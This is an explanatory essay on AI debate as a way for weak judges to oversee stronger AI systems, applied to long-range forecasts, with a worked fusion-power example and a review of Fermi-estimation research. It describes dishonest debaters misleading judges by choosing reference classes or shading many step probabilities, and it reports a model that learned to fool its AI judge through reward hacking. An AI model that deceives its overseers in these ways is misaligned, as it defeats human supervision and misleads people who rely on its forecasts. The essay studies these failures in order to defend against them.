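# Breaking long-term forecasts into claims that an AI debate judge can check today

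## What a judge in an AI debate can check about the future

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The debaters narrow their disagreement step by step to a single leaf claim, one small enough for the judge to decide directly without mastering the subject. The judge's verdict on that claim decides the debate.

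Most work on AI debate concerns questions that already have an answer, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. A long-term forecast gives a probability for an event that nobody can confirm or rule out for years, so the judge has to decide before the outcome is known. People have good reason to ask AI systems for such forecasts, because these systems have become strong forecasters over shorter periods. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. In a 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the margin was far too small to be statistically significant.

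A system that forecasts well can still report something other than its best estimate. A debate can catch this only if the debaters have a decomposition of the forecast, meaning a set of smaller claims (sub-claims) and a rule for combining them into an answer to the original question. The judge must be able to check at least some of the sub-claims now.

### From a large question to a leaf claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two debaters. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's, and they then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for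 Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments, without covering everything relevant about either place, and each debater has a reason to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

Their mathematical example shows the narrowing more exactly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie below 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is committed to 75 in the upper half, which has only 73, so Bob disputes that half. If she shifts the error to the lower half, Bob disputes that one instead. Alice then splits the disputed range again, and after about ten rounds she is defending the claim that one particular number is prime when it isn't. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is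 prime.

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, because a liar has to defend every part of a false account while the opponent needs to refute only one. If that holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others, and they offered a small test in which an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal and the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

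In *Writeup*, an account of experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between humans on physics puzzles. The dishonest side dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak part of its case. In response, the researchers added a rule that the debaters pick one disputed claim and the next round concerns only that claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

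By 2026 researchers had begun to train models using debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on a weaker AI judge's verdicts (RLAIF) learned to fool the judge (reward hacking). When they added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. They used mathematics problems with known answers and had to cap the critic's word count, because an uncapped critic won almost every time by writing at length.

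### Why a distant forecast strains the argument

The prime-counting debate ends with a number the judge can test, and the digit debate ends with pixels nobody can fake. Irving and colleagues require this kind of evidence. Debaters may show the judge small pieces of a large body of evidence, but the pieces must be impossible to fake. Debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads, for example, if nobody ever reveals the coin.

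Suppose that in 2026, two debaters disagree about whether a planned high-speed rail line will carry passengers by the end of 2040. One puts the probability at 40% and the other at 80%. No document available in 2026 contains the answer. A probability also can't be checked against a fact in the way that the claim "there are 168 primes below 1,000" can. For arguments that pile up weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it. This helps with exaggeration, but the debaters would then argue about whether 80% is too high, which the judge can't look up either.

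Waiting until 2040 would not settle which debater's forecast was better. If the true chance that the line opens by then is 40%, there are four chances in ten that it opens and the debater who said 80% looks like the better forecaster.

Forecasters handle this by scoring many predictions together. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the line opens, the 40% forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and the 80% forecast scores 0.04. If it doesn't, they score 0.16 and 0.64. With a true chance of 40%, the expected scores are

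- for saying 40%: 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24
- for saying 80%: 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.40

In general, someone who says *q* when the true probability is *p* can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A rule like this, under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, is called a proper scoring rule. It rewards honesty on average over many questions with known outcomes, but the judge of the rail debate has only one question, and its outcome is not yet known.

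The judge could check each debater's record on shorter-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking people who forecast artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, on questions that resolve in six to 24 months, because nobody can directly test their accuracy on that event. A good record is a reason to listen to a debater, but it is weaker evidence for a particular number the debater gives for 2040. The paper treats extending such methods to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

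A debater could avoid the question by saying that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can defend the admission against the opponent, because otherwise "nobody can know" would win every debate. For the rail line, the admission would be too easy to defend if the judge heard only the question itself. It becomes harder to defend once the opponent presents evidence about the parts of the question.

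### Five kinds of sub-claim

The debater who says 40% might build the number like this. For the state to open the line, parliament must vote the money (A), the state must then buy the land (B), and the builders must finish by the end of 2040 (C). The product rule of probability gives the chance of all three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying 0.8 for the vote, 0.9 for the land and 0.5 for the building work gives 0.36. Each factor after the first is a conditional step, the probability of one stage given that all the earlier stages have happened. The whole sequence is a chain. Fermi estimation similarly breaks an unknown quantity into several that are easier to estimate.

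The line could also open another way. If parliament refuses the money (probability 0.2), a private consortium might still build it in time (say 0.2, given the refusal), which adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. These two routes can't both happen, so their probabilities simply add, to 0.40. For routes that can overlap, the rule subtracts the overlap so that it doesn't count twice:

P(R₁ or R₂) = P(R₁) + P(R₂) − P(R₁ and R₂)

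A forecast of this form yields five kinds of sub-claim.

| Kind | Example | Can the judge settle it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | The transport ministry has asked parliament for the money. | Yes |
| Base rate | Of 24 comparable lines with money and land in hand, 12 opened within the time allowed. | Partly |
| Conditional step | If parliament votes the money, the state will buy the land with probability 0.9. | No |
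| Combination | Given the three steps, the state's route has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5. | Yes |
| No other route | Only the state or a private consortium could open the line by 2040. | Partly |

Present facts make good leaf claims because the judge can check them directly, for example by reading the budget request. But a debater can win on every present fact and still be wrong about 2040, because the forecast also depends on the claims in the table's other rows.

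A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The judge can check the count, but no archive records which class is the right one. Suppose the opponent replies that only two of the eight lines in the same country opened in time. Both counts may be accurate, but replacing 0.5 with 0.25 for the building work lowers the forecast from 40% to 22%. To choose between them, the judge has to rely on arguments about which lines resemble this one. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI forecaster that recommend thinking about base rates and warn that a good one can be hard to find for relatively unique events. Many of the events that people most want to forecast decades ahead are relatively unique.

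With a conditional step, the judge can examine the evidence behind the number but has no outcome to compare it with, because neither the condition nor the result has happened. If parliament refuses the money, nobody will ever observe how often the state would have bought the land. The judge also can't safely hand the step to a proven AI forecaster. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before he wrote in November 2026. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters.

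He also separates conditional questions from causal ones. An economy may do badly after a party wins because the bad economy caused the party's win. Debaters using the product rule don't have to establish causation, because they need only estimate how likely the land purchase is if the vote passes, whatever the reason.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues identified a further problem with steps that involve chance. Their method of halving a dispute works for a simulation in which each state determines the next. If every step is partly random, a dishonest debater can choose the random part so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. The opponent may then find no step to challenge. They left open how to design a debate for such cases.

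The combination claim is easier to check. The product rule is a theorem, so the judge only has to check the arithmetic and whether each number is the probability the rule requires. A common mistake would be using the overall chance that the state buys the land, 0.72, instead of the chance given that the money is there, 0.9. That counts the risk of a refused vote twice and lowers the state's route from 36% to about 29%. A judge can catch this by asking whether the figure is conditional on the money being there. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into its theory of debate. All parties agree at the start on a simple combining rule, and a human must be able to verify easily that correct answers to the sub-claims produce a correct answer to the original question. The theory also requires stability, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims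 can't overturn the result.

A decomposition can be incomplete even when the multiplication is correct. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest arguments often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. A debater who wanted a low number for the rail line could defend the state's three steps accurately and never mention the consortium. The judge can reject the claim that no route is missing if an opponent names a credible one, but can't confirm it if the opponent names nothing, because the opponent may have failed to think of one. The longer the horizon, the more room there is for routes that nobody in 2026 has imagined. A related difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a long argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, though neither can find the faulty step.

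### Evidence from related cases

No published experiment appears to have run an AI debate on forecasts that take years to resolve, so the evidence has to come from short-term forecasts, long-term forecasts that people built from parts without a debate, and debates about settled facts. One closely related study, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), has language models deliberate over Metaculus-style forecasting questions.

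The gap exists because an experimenter must know the right answer to measure whether a judge reached it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 121 fact-checked claims about COVID-19, deliberately screening out claims whose truth depended heavily on the date. Over 448 debates, human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

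The judges' Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. So debate left judges better at choosing between true and false, but their stated probabilities were only slightly better than a constant 50%, even on questions with known answers.

The choice of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the AI judges showed no comparable gain and some got worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation from code and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better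 than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and nobody has tested this pattern on forecasts. If it holds for them, debate should help least with conditional steps, because even a diligent judge has no outcome to check them against.

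## A ten-year forecast taken apart, and how small errors multiply

Suppose that in December 2026 two AI debaters disagree about whether a fusion plant will sell electricity to a public grid by the end of 2036. Fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei, and no power station runs on it yet. The optimist puts the chance at 32%, and the sceptic puts it at 4%. The debate and its probabilities are invented, but the facts and records that the debaters cite are real.

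Both debaters use the same five steps. Several companies are trying, so a step counts as complete if at least one of them has got that far. A plant could sell some power while drawing more from the grid than it supplied, so the debaters agree to count only a plant that supplies more than it draws.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| A design can generate more electricity than the whole plant uses | 0.70 | 0.60 |
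| The company raises the money for a full plant | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| It gets a licence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| It finishes building in time | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| It connects to the grid and sells power by the end of 2036 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| All five | 0.32 | 0.04 |

### Facts and records for each step

The judge can establish that no fusion reactor yet produces net energy. A fusion reaction at the US National Ignition Facility briefly gave out more energy than it consumed in 2022. But no team has built a reactor that runs continuously or leaves a surplus, according to Gibney (2026), *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a leading American fusion company, agrees on its blog that only one machine has ever achieved net fusion energy (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The company expects its own demonstration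 machine, SPARC, to be the next. Its chief executive says SPARC is "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*).

A fusion plant can get more energy from its fuel than it puts in and still produce no surplus electricity. A summary on Slashdot gives the expected figures for ARC, the power plant that Commonwealth wants to build after SPARC. About 1.13 gigawatts of fusion power would yield 500 megawatts of electricity, of which the plant would use 100 and send 400 to the grid. The 1.13 figure is near the middle of a range from 0.9 to 1.3, so even the design figures are open to dispute.

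The judge would face a dispute between physicists over Helion, another American company. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports that John Slough, whose research led to the company, thinks its method of firing plasmas together makes them unstable before enough fusion can happen. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, replies that the pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow. Helion publishes little data, and no published result confirms net power from its latest prototype. A judge with no training in plasma physics could verify all these facts and still not know who is right.

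This step has almost no base rate, because only one machine has achieved even net fusion energy. Past deadlines provide a little evidence, since Helion once projected net electricity by 2024 and missed that date. The debaters' estimates of 0.70 and 0.60 are mostly judgement.

Funding is better documented. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, reports that Helion's latest round reached $500 million in September. The sceptic can cite the industry's own estimate of its needs. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* puts the companies' combined needs at $77 billion, eight times what investors had committed by the time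 of the 2025 survey. The survey report adds that the industry will probably need less, because some companies will merge or drop out. Ideally, the judge would know how often a company with a proven fusion design goes on to raise the money for a full plant, but no company has yet reached that point.

The debaters agree about licensing. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to treat fusion machines as facilities that handle radioactive by-product material, which lets many states license them. Tennessee issued a licence to Type One Energy in August 2026 (Nuclear Newswire, *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy*, 2026). Type One will build a prototype first and expects a 400-megawatt plant to be fully running by 2034. Washington State has granted Helion two licences for its plant (Łysoń, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia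 i działkę*, 2026). These approvals are encouraging, but a base rate would also need the number of applications that failed, and a handful of approvals is too few to distinguish a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.85.

Construction has a much longer record. A study that Boston University summarises found that the average energy project takes almost two years longer than planned and costs 40% more. Nuclear plants had the worst delays, and their average cost overrun was 102.5%. The study covered 662 projects in 83 countries, according to Power Magazine.

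pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) reports that 22 to 26 of the reactors now under construction are behind schedule. Energi Media's *'Revival' interrupted* gives the total as 63, so between 35% and 41% are late. The optimist therefore puts the chance of finishing on time at 0.60. The sceptic objects that some of these unfinished reactors may not have had time to fall behind. Also, 32 of the 63 are in China and none is in the Americas, where Commonwealth, Helion and Type One all plan to build.

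A late plant can still meet a 2036 deadline, so neither reading quite fits the question. Commonwealth aims to open ARC in the early 2030s, so a two-year delay would leave time to spare. The same delay would use up all of Type One's margin. Helion has the most slack, because it agreed to open its plant by 2028 and supply Microsoft by the following year, though Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found it hedging on that timeline in September. The useful figure would be the share of first-of-a-kind plants that finished more than two, four or seven years late, which an average delay doesn't provide.

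Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, distrusts such records altogether. IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026) quotes his warning against "the fallacy that the past is prologue" and gives his reasons, which include better computing, AI and advanced materials. If the optimist made this argument, the judge could reasonably ask whether any of these had yet shortened construction of a comparable plant.

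For the last step, the judge can confirm that Commonwealth has applied for a grid connection. In April 2026 it applied to connect ARC to the grid that the operator PJM runs across 13 states and Washington, D.C., the first such application by a fusion company to a major grid operator, according to Scientific American's *Could fusion energy soon join the U.S. power grid?*. S&P Global (2026) counts 715 projects in the same round of applications. The American Public Power Association reports that the typical project takes more than five years from application to operation. Five years from April 2026 would be April 2031, which leaves time for delays before the end of 2036.

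Grid connection also has the largest set of past cases. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), a report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tracks requests to connect power plants to the US grid. Of 19,510 requests from 2000 to 2019, 19% had led to operating plants by the end of 2024. The sceptic's 0.19 comes from this figure.

### A dispute the judge can settle

The grid step accounts for most of the gap between the two forecasts, so the optimist attacks it. The step concerns a plant that already has its funding, licence and buildings. The optimist argues that the 19% comes from a count that includes every developer who gave up for lack of money or a permit. The earlier steps already allow for those failures, so the sceptic is counting them twice.

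The sceptic replies that the grid alone can stop a project, since a developer may face a large bill for upgrades. More than a third of applicants have withdrawn even after signing a connection agreement.

The debaters narrow this to one leaf claim, that the failures behind the 19% include projects that stopped for reasons unrelated to the grid. The judge opens the Berkeley report, which shows that developers can withdraw at any point and lists financing, market conditions and permitting among the likely causes of withdrawals. The judge rules for the optimist. The check takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of fusion.

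So far the method has worked as its designers intended. The sceptic lost the round because it made a checkable mistake when it failed to condition on the earlier stages. But under the rules that Barnes and colleagues tested, this round decides the whole debate, so the judge has endorsed 32%. The ruling doesn't support that number, because it shows only that 0.19 is too low for this step, or at least badly founded, and gives no reason to believe 0.90. The report has no count of finished plants that failed to connect.

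The sceptic could have chosen a better reference class: projects with signed connection agreements. Of the agreements that developers signed from 2000 to 2021, 49% had led to operating plants by the end of 2024. This class excludes projects that developers withdrew before signing, but still includes signed projects that were never built. Using 0.49 instead of 0.19 raises the sceptic's forecast from 4% to just under 10%, which makes the round much harder for the optimist to win.

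### Many base rates from one report

The same Berkeley report contains several other numbers that could have been used for the grid step. The last column below combines each with the optimist's other four probabilities.

| Past cases counted | Share in operation by the end of 2024 | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, weighted by generating capacity | 13% | 5% |
| All requests | 19% | 7% |
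| Requests for gas plants | 30% | 11% |
| Signed agreements | 49% | 18% |
| Requests for nuclear plants | 58% | 21% |

A debater could defend any of these rows without making a false statement. For the gas-plant row, they could cite an ABC 17 News report of the views of Rob Gramlich, who runs a grid consultancy. He says that connecting a fusion plant isn't much different from connecting other kinds, and that a 400-megawatt plant is similar in capacity to a gas plant. A debater who wanted a higher number could reply that investors and regulators will treat a fusion plant more like a nuclear one. An opponent could then accept the nuclear class but count capacity instead of requests, which lowers the share from 58% to 21% because the larger nuclear projects failed more often.

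The forecast changes by a factor of about 4.5 from the top row to the bottom. All the figures are accurate, so checking them can't protect the judge. A debater who wants to mislead can choose the answer first and then find a class that produces it, and the count will pass every check.

One precaution is to make both debaters commit to a class before anyone looks up the counts. This would work better with people than with AI systems, which may already know the published counts from training. Another precaution is to make a debater report the result for every class that either side considers relevant. The judge would then see the range from 13% to 58%, and that the number for this step depends on an argument about resemblance.

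### Ten small errors in the same direction

A debater can also mislead without a dramatic choice anywhere. Shading means moving many step probabilities slightly in the same direction, each by too little to look wrong. Its effect is easiest to see in a stylised chain of ten steps, each with a true probability of 0.90:

- honest chain: 0.90¹⁰ = 0.35
- chain shaded to 0.85: 0.85¹⁰ = 0.20
- ratio: (0.90 / 0.85)¹⁰ = 1.77

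An opponent who raises each step to 0.95 gets 60%. So two debaters can arrive at 20% and 60% even though neither is off by more than 0.05 on any step. The effect is smaller in shorter chains. Taking 0.05 off each of the optimist's five fusion numbers lowers the forecast from 32% to 23%.

Honest mistakes of the same size distort the forecast much less, provided they are independent. If a forecaster misses each step by 0.05 but is as likely to go high as low, some of the errors cancel. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, an error of 0.05 on a step of 0.90 shifts the answer by about 0.056. Ten shifts in the same direction add up to about 0.57, which is the factor of 1.77. Ten independent shifts typically add up to only √10 × 0.056, or about 0.18, a factor of about 1.2.

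The difference widens as the chain gets longer, because aligned errors grow in proportion to the number of steps and independent ones in proportion to its square root. Over 40 steps, estimating each step at 0.85 instead of 0.90 changes the result by a factor of almost 10, while independent errors of the same size typically change it by a factor of about 1.4. The direction of the errors is also informative, because if each were equally likely to fall on either side, all ten would fall on the low side in only one of 1,024 chains.

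### One step compared with all ten

The judge doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to compare each claim with past cases. Suppose one step has 20 past cases. The judge should expect 18 successes if the true rate is 0.90 and 17 if it is 0.85, so the shading on this step changes the expected count by only one case.

Chance easily produces a difference of that size. The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically strays from the true one, and for a rate *p* in *n* cases it is

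√(p(1 − p) / n)

With *p* = 0.90 and *n* = 20, this comes to 0.067, which is larger than the 0.05 of shading. By a common rule of thumb, a gap deserves attention once it reaches two standard errors. For that, the judge would need

n = 0.90 × 0.10 × (2 / 0.05)² = 144 cases

Few steps in a forecast about new technology have 144 comparable precedents. Even with that many, the observed gap would reach two standard errors only about half the time, because chance lowers the observed rate about as often as it raises it.

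Now suppose that each of the ten steps has its own 20 past cases, and that the judge looks at all 200 together. The honest numbers predict 180 successes and the shaded ones 170. The standard error of the pooled rate is √(0.09 / 200) = 0.021, so the same 0.05 is now about 2.4 standard errors. The shading can show up in the whole set although no single step gives it away. (These figures take the standard error at the true rate of 0.90. A judge who works from the claimed 0.85 would need 204 cases for one step, and would find a pooled gap of 2.0.)

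If the judge checks only a single leaf claim, the debate leaves most of this evidence unused. The opponent has to pick one step, perhaps the seventh, for which the debater claimed a probability of 0.85. The judge finds 18 successes in 20 cases, sees nothing odd, and lets the claim stand without seeing the other 180 cases. Shading is a simple case of the problem with random steps that Irving and colleagues left open.

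The opponent would do better to make a leaf claim about the pattern itself, that the records contain 180 successes over all ten steps while the debater's numbers predict 170. Checking this takes ten look-ups and some addition, but the debate's rules must allow a leaf claim about the whole chain.

### Trying the remedies

Scoring every step puts the same idea into the rules. If an honest debater says 0.90 at every step and one who shades the estimate says 0.85, the honest debater gets the better Brier score on the past cases whenever more than 87.5% of them were successes. This happens about 68% of the time on a single step with 20 cases, which helps only a little, and about 85% of the time on all 200 cases.

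Scoring each step once its outcome is known would be slower and weaker. Misstating a step's probability by 0.05 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.05² = 0.0025, and a debater might gladly accept that penalty to win. Many steps would also never be scored, because once one step fails, the later ones are not tested. With ten steps at 0.90 each, only about 6.5 would be tested on average.

A base rate for the whole event avoids the steps, so the debaters can't hide anything between them. The honest and shaded chains give 35% and 20% for the whole event, a gap of 15 points, compared with 5 points at each step. About 40 past cases of the whole event would make the 15-point gap equal to two standard errors. That is far fewer than the 144 needed for the 5-point gap, but even 40 cases are hard to find.

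Fusion may have one precedent. Realta Fusion announced in June 2026 that its machine had powered a string of light bulbs. *First generation of electric power from a fusion machine reported* (Lobner, 2026) compares this with a similar milestone at an early nuclear reactor and the commercial plants that followed. One precedent can suggest what is possible, but it isn't enough to choose between a probability of 20% and one of 35%.

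Surveys of fusion companies are a poor guide to when commercial fusion will arrive. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) describes confidence as growing because 71% of companies expect commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s, up from just over two-thirds in 2021. But World Nuclear News reported that 84% of companies in the 2025 survey expected grid power before the end of the 2030s. If the questions were comparable, confidence fell within a year. The companies also depend on investors who believe in their timelines, so their answers aren't independent evidence.

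The opponent can also offer its own decomposition. If it uses the same ten steps, the judge sees the first debater give 0.85 and the opponent give 0.90 on every step. Such a regular gap is suspicious, but it would look the same whether the first debater was shading its estimates down or the opponent was shading its estimates up. The judge still has to use the past cases to decide between them.

A rival built along different lines is more useful. In the fusion debate, the optimist could divide the question by plant instead of by stage. Helion, Commonwealth and Type One each have a plant due before 2036. Give each a 15% chance of selling power by the deadline, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

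1 − 0.85³ = 0.39

if their fates are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 0.15. The sceptic's corrected chain gave just under 10%, so someone has to explain the gap. The explanation probably involves how much the three projects have in common, and that is a better subject for a debate than whether funding deserves 0.85 or 0.90. A second structure may also bring out a route that the first one omitted. It works as a kind of consistency check, though two decompositions can agree and both be wrong.

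### Where the arithmetic stops helping

The figure of 2.4 standard errors assumes 200 separate cases, but a debater is likely to follow the same projects through successive steps. If 20 projects start and 90% survive each step, only about eight reach the tenth. The ten steps together then give about 130 outcomes, and the gap shrinks to 1.9 standard errors.

Shared causes weaken the evidence further. Suppose each of 20 countries supplies one case for each of the ten steps, and outcomes within a country have a correlation of 0.2 because the same government and builders affect them all. The variance of the pooled rate rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the gap falls from 2.4 standard errors to 1.4. If the outcomes within each country were perfectly correlated, the judge would get no more evidence from ten steps than from one.

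A debater's honest mistakes can also share a cause. Someone who overrates fusion engineers will probably be too hopeful about net energy, construction and the grid connection. These errors all push the forecast in the same direction, as deliberate shading does. A judge can use a pooled test to detect this bias across the whole chain. The test can't show whether the debater is dishonest or mistaken, but the forecast needs correcting in either case.

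The choice of reference class does more harm than either. If a debater picks a defensible class with an 85% success rate for every step, the 200 cases will agree with the shaded numbers and the debater will pass the pooled test. Scoring every step would then reward the debater who chose the classes. The test is worth running only if the opponent can challenge the classes first, and the judge has to settle those challenges by deciding how closely each class resembles its step.

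The judge could barely apply the test in the fusion debate, because net energy, funding and licensing have almost no past cases. Construction and grid connection have hundreds or thousands, though the debaters disagree about which ones count. The sceptic could lower the forecast from 32% to 27% by taking 0.05 off each of the optimist's numbers for net energy, funding and licensing. The judge could not detect this from any record that exists in 2026.

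## Fermi estimation and superforecasters: does breaking up a question help?

The two fusion debaters multiplied five estimates, assuming that each part is easier to judge than the whole. Psychologists have tested that assumption on people since the 1970s, mostly with quantities such as a year's tobacco production and sometimes with probabilities. Splitting the question made estimates much more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others.

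The method takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to work out unfamiliar quantities from familiar ones. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked students how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Few people have any idea. But someone might guess that the country had 200 million people in families of four, which makes 50 million families. If 80% of those families owned a camera and 30% of the camera owners had a Polaroid, that leaves 12 million families. At five packs a year each, 70% of them colour, the answer comes to 42 million. The true figure was 51 million. (The guesses here are invented, but the steps are the ones the researchers gave their students.)

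Some of these guesses are surely wrong, but one that is too high can offset one that is too low. If one factor is 20% too high and another is 20% too low, the product is 4% too low, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the opposite case, in which both factors are 20% too high and the product is 44% too high.

As in the ten-step chain, independent errors cancel only in part, so splitting a question helps only if people know the parts much better than the whole. Suppose a direct guess about film is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and a guess about each of the six parts by a factor of 1.5. If the six errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors all go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of about 11, which is slightly worse than the direct guess.

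### What superforecasters do

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner popularised Fermi estimation as a forecasting technique in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). Superforecasters were the most accurate volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a team Tetlock co-led in forecasting tournaments funded by the American intelligence agencies. According to Tetlock and Gardner, superforecasters split a question into parts and start by looking for a base rate. They then adjust it for what is special about the case, and revise the forecast in small steps as news arrives.

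One tournament question was whether investigators would find raised levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who had died years earlier. The superforecaster Bill Flack first asked whether polonium would still be detectable after so long. Then he listed the ways it could have got there: foreign or Palestinian enemies might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have planted it after his death. He didn't have to decide which story was true, because any of them would make the answer "yes". A judge could check the physics in a textbook, but the chance that someone planted the polonium is a matter of opinion, however finely Flack divided the question.

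The tournaments can't show how much of the superforecasters' success came from splitting questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters also stood out for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. They had training in probability, worked in teams, and spent more time deliberating and updating. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to training, so it could measure the training's effect. But the course taught several habits together, including using base rates and averaging different estimates, and no group was trained only in splitting questions.

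Updating is also of little use to a debate judge. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, infer from earlier tournaments that the most useful forecasters of distant dangers will probably be people who revise short-range beliefs well, rather than long-range visionaries. Someone who starts at 40% and moves to 75% as news comes in will score well on average over the life of a question, but a judge has to rule on the 40%, before that news arrives.

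### Experiments with quantities

The Polaroid question was one of five that Armstrong and his co-authors put to 151 students at the Wharton School. In each class, about half the students answered directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers calculated the estimate from their answers. The people who wrote the smaller questions didn't yet know the true answers. To score each answer, the researchers divided the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller, so 1 is perfect and 10 means wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

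Splitting the question significantly improved the median score in nine of 13 comparisons and worsened it in only one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting barely helped with the number of American families, which the students already knew roughly. It helped most on a question about a radio contest in which Philadelphia high-school pupils handwrote postcards advertising chewing gum. In one group, splitting reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which was still too inaccurate to be useful.

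The size of the gain is uncertain because the direct answers varied so much between groups. For tobacco, the median direct answer was wrong by a factor of 103 in the first group, 18 in the second and 9 in the third. The split answers were wrong by factors of only 2.1 to 7.4.

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting a question helps mainly with numbers that are both very large and very uncertain, because people have no feel for them. They went back to two earlier sets of experiments and found large gains on all nine problems of that kind, and no overall gain on the other six. They then ran a new experiment with 280 people and ten problems. The table gives the typical factor by which people's estimates were wrong.

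| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct answer | Split answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
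| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
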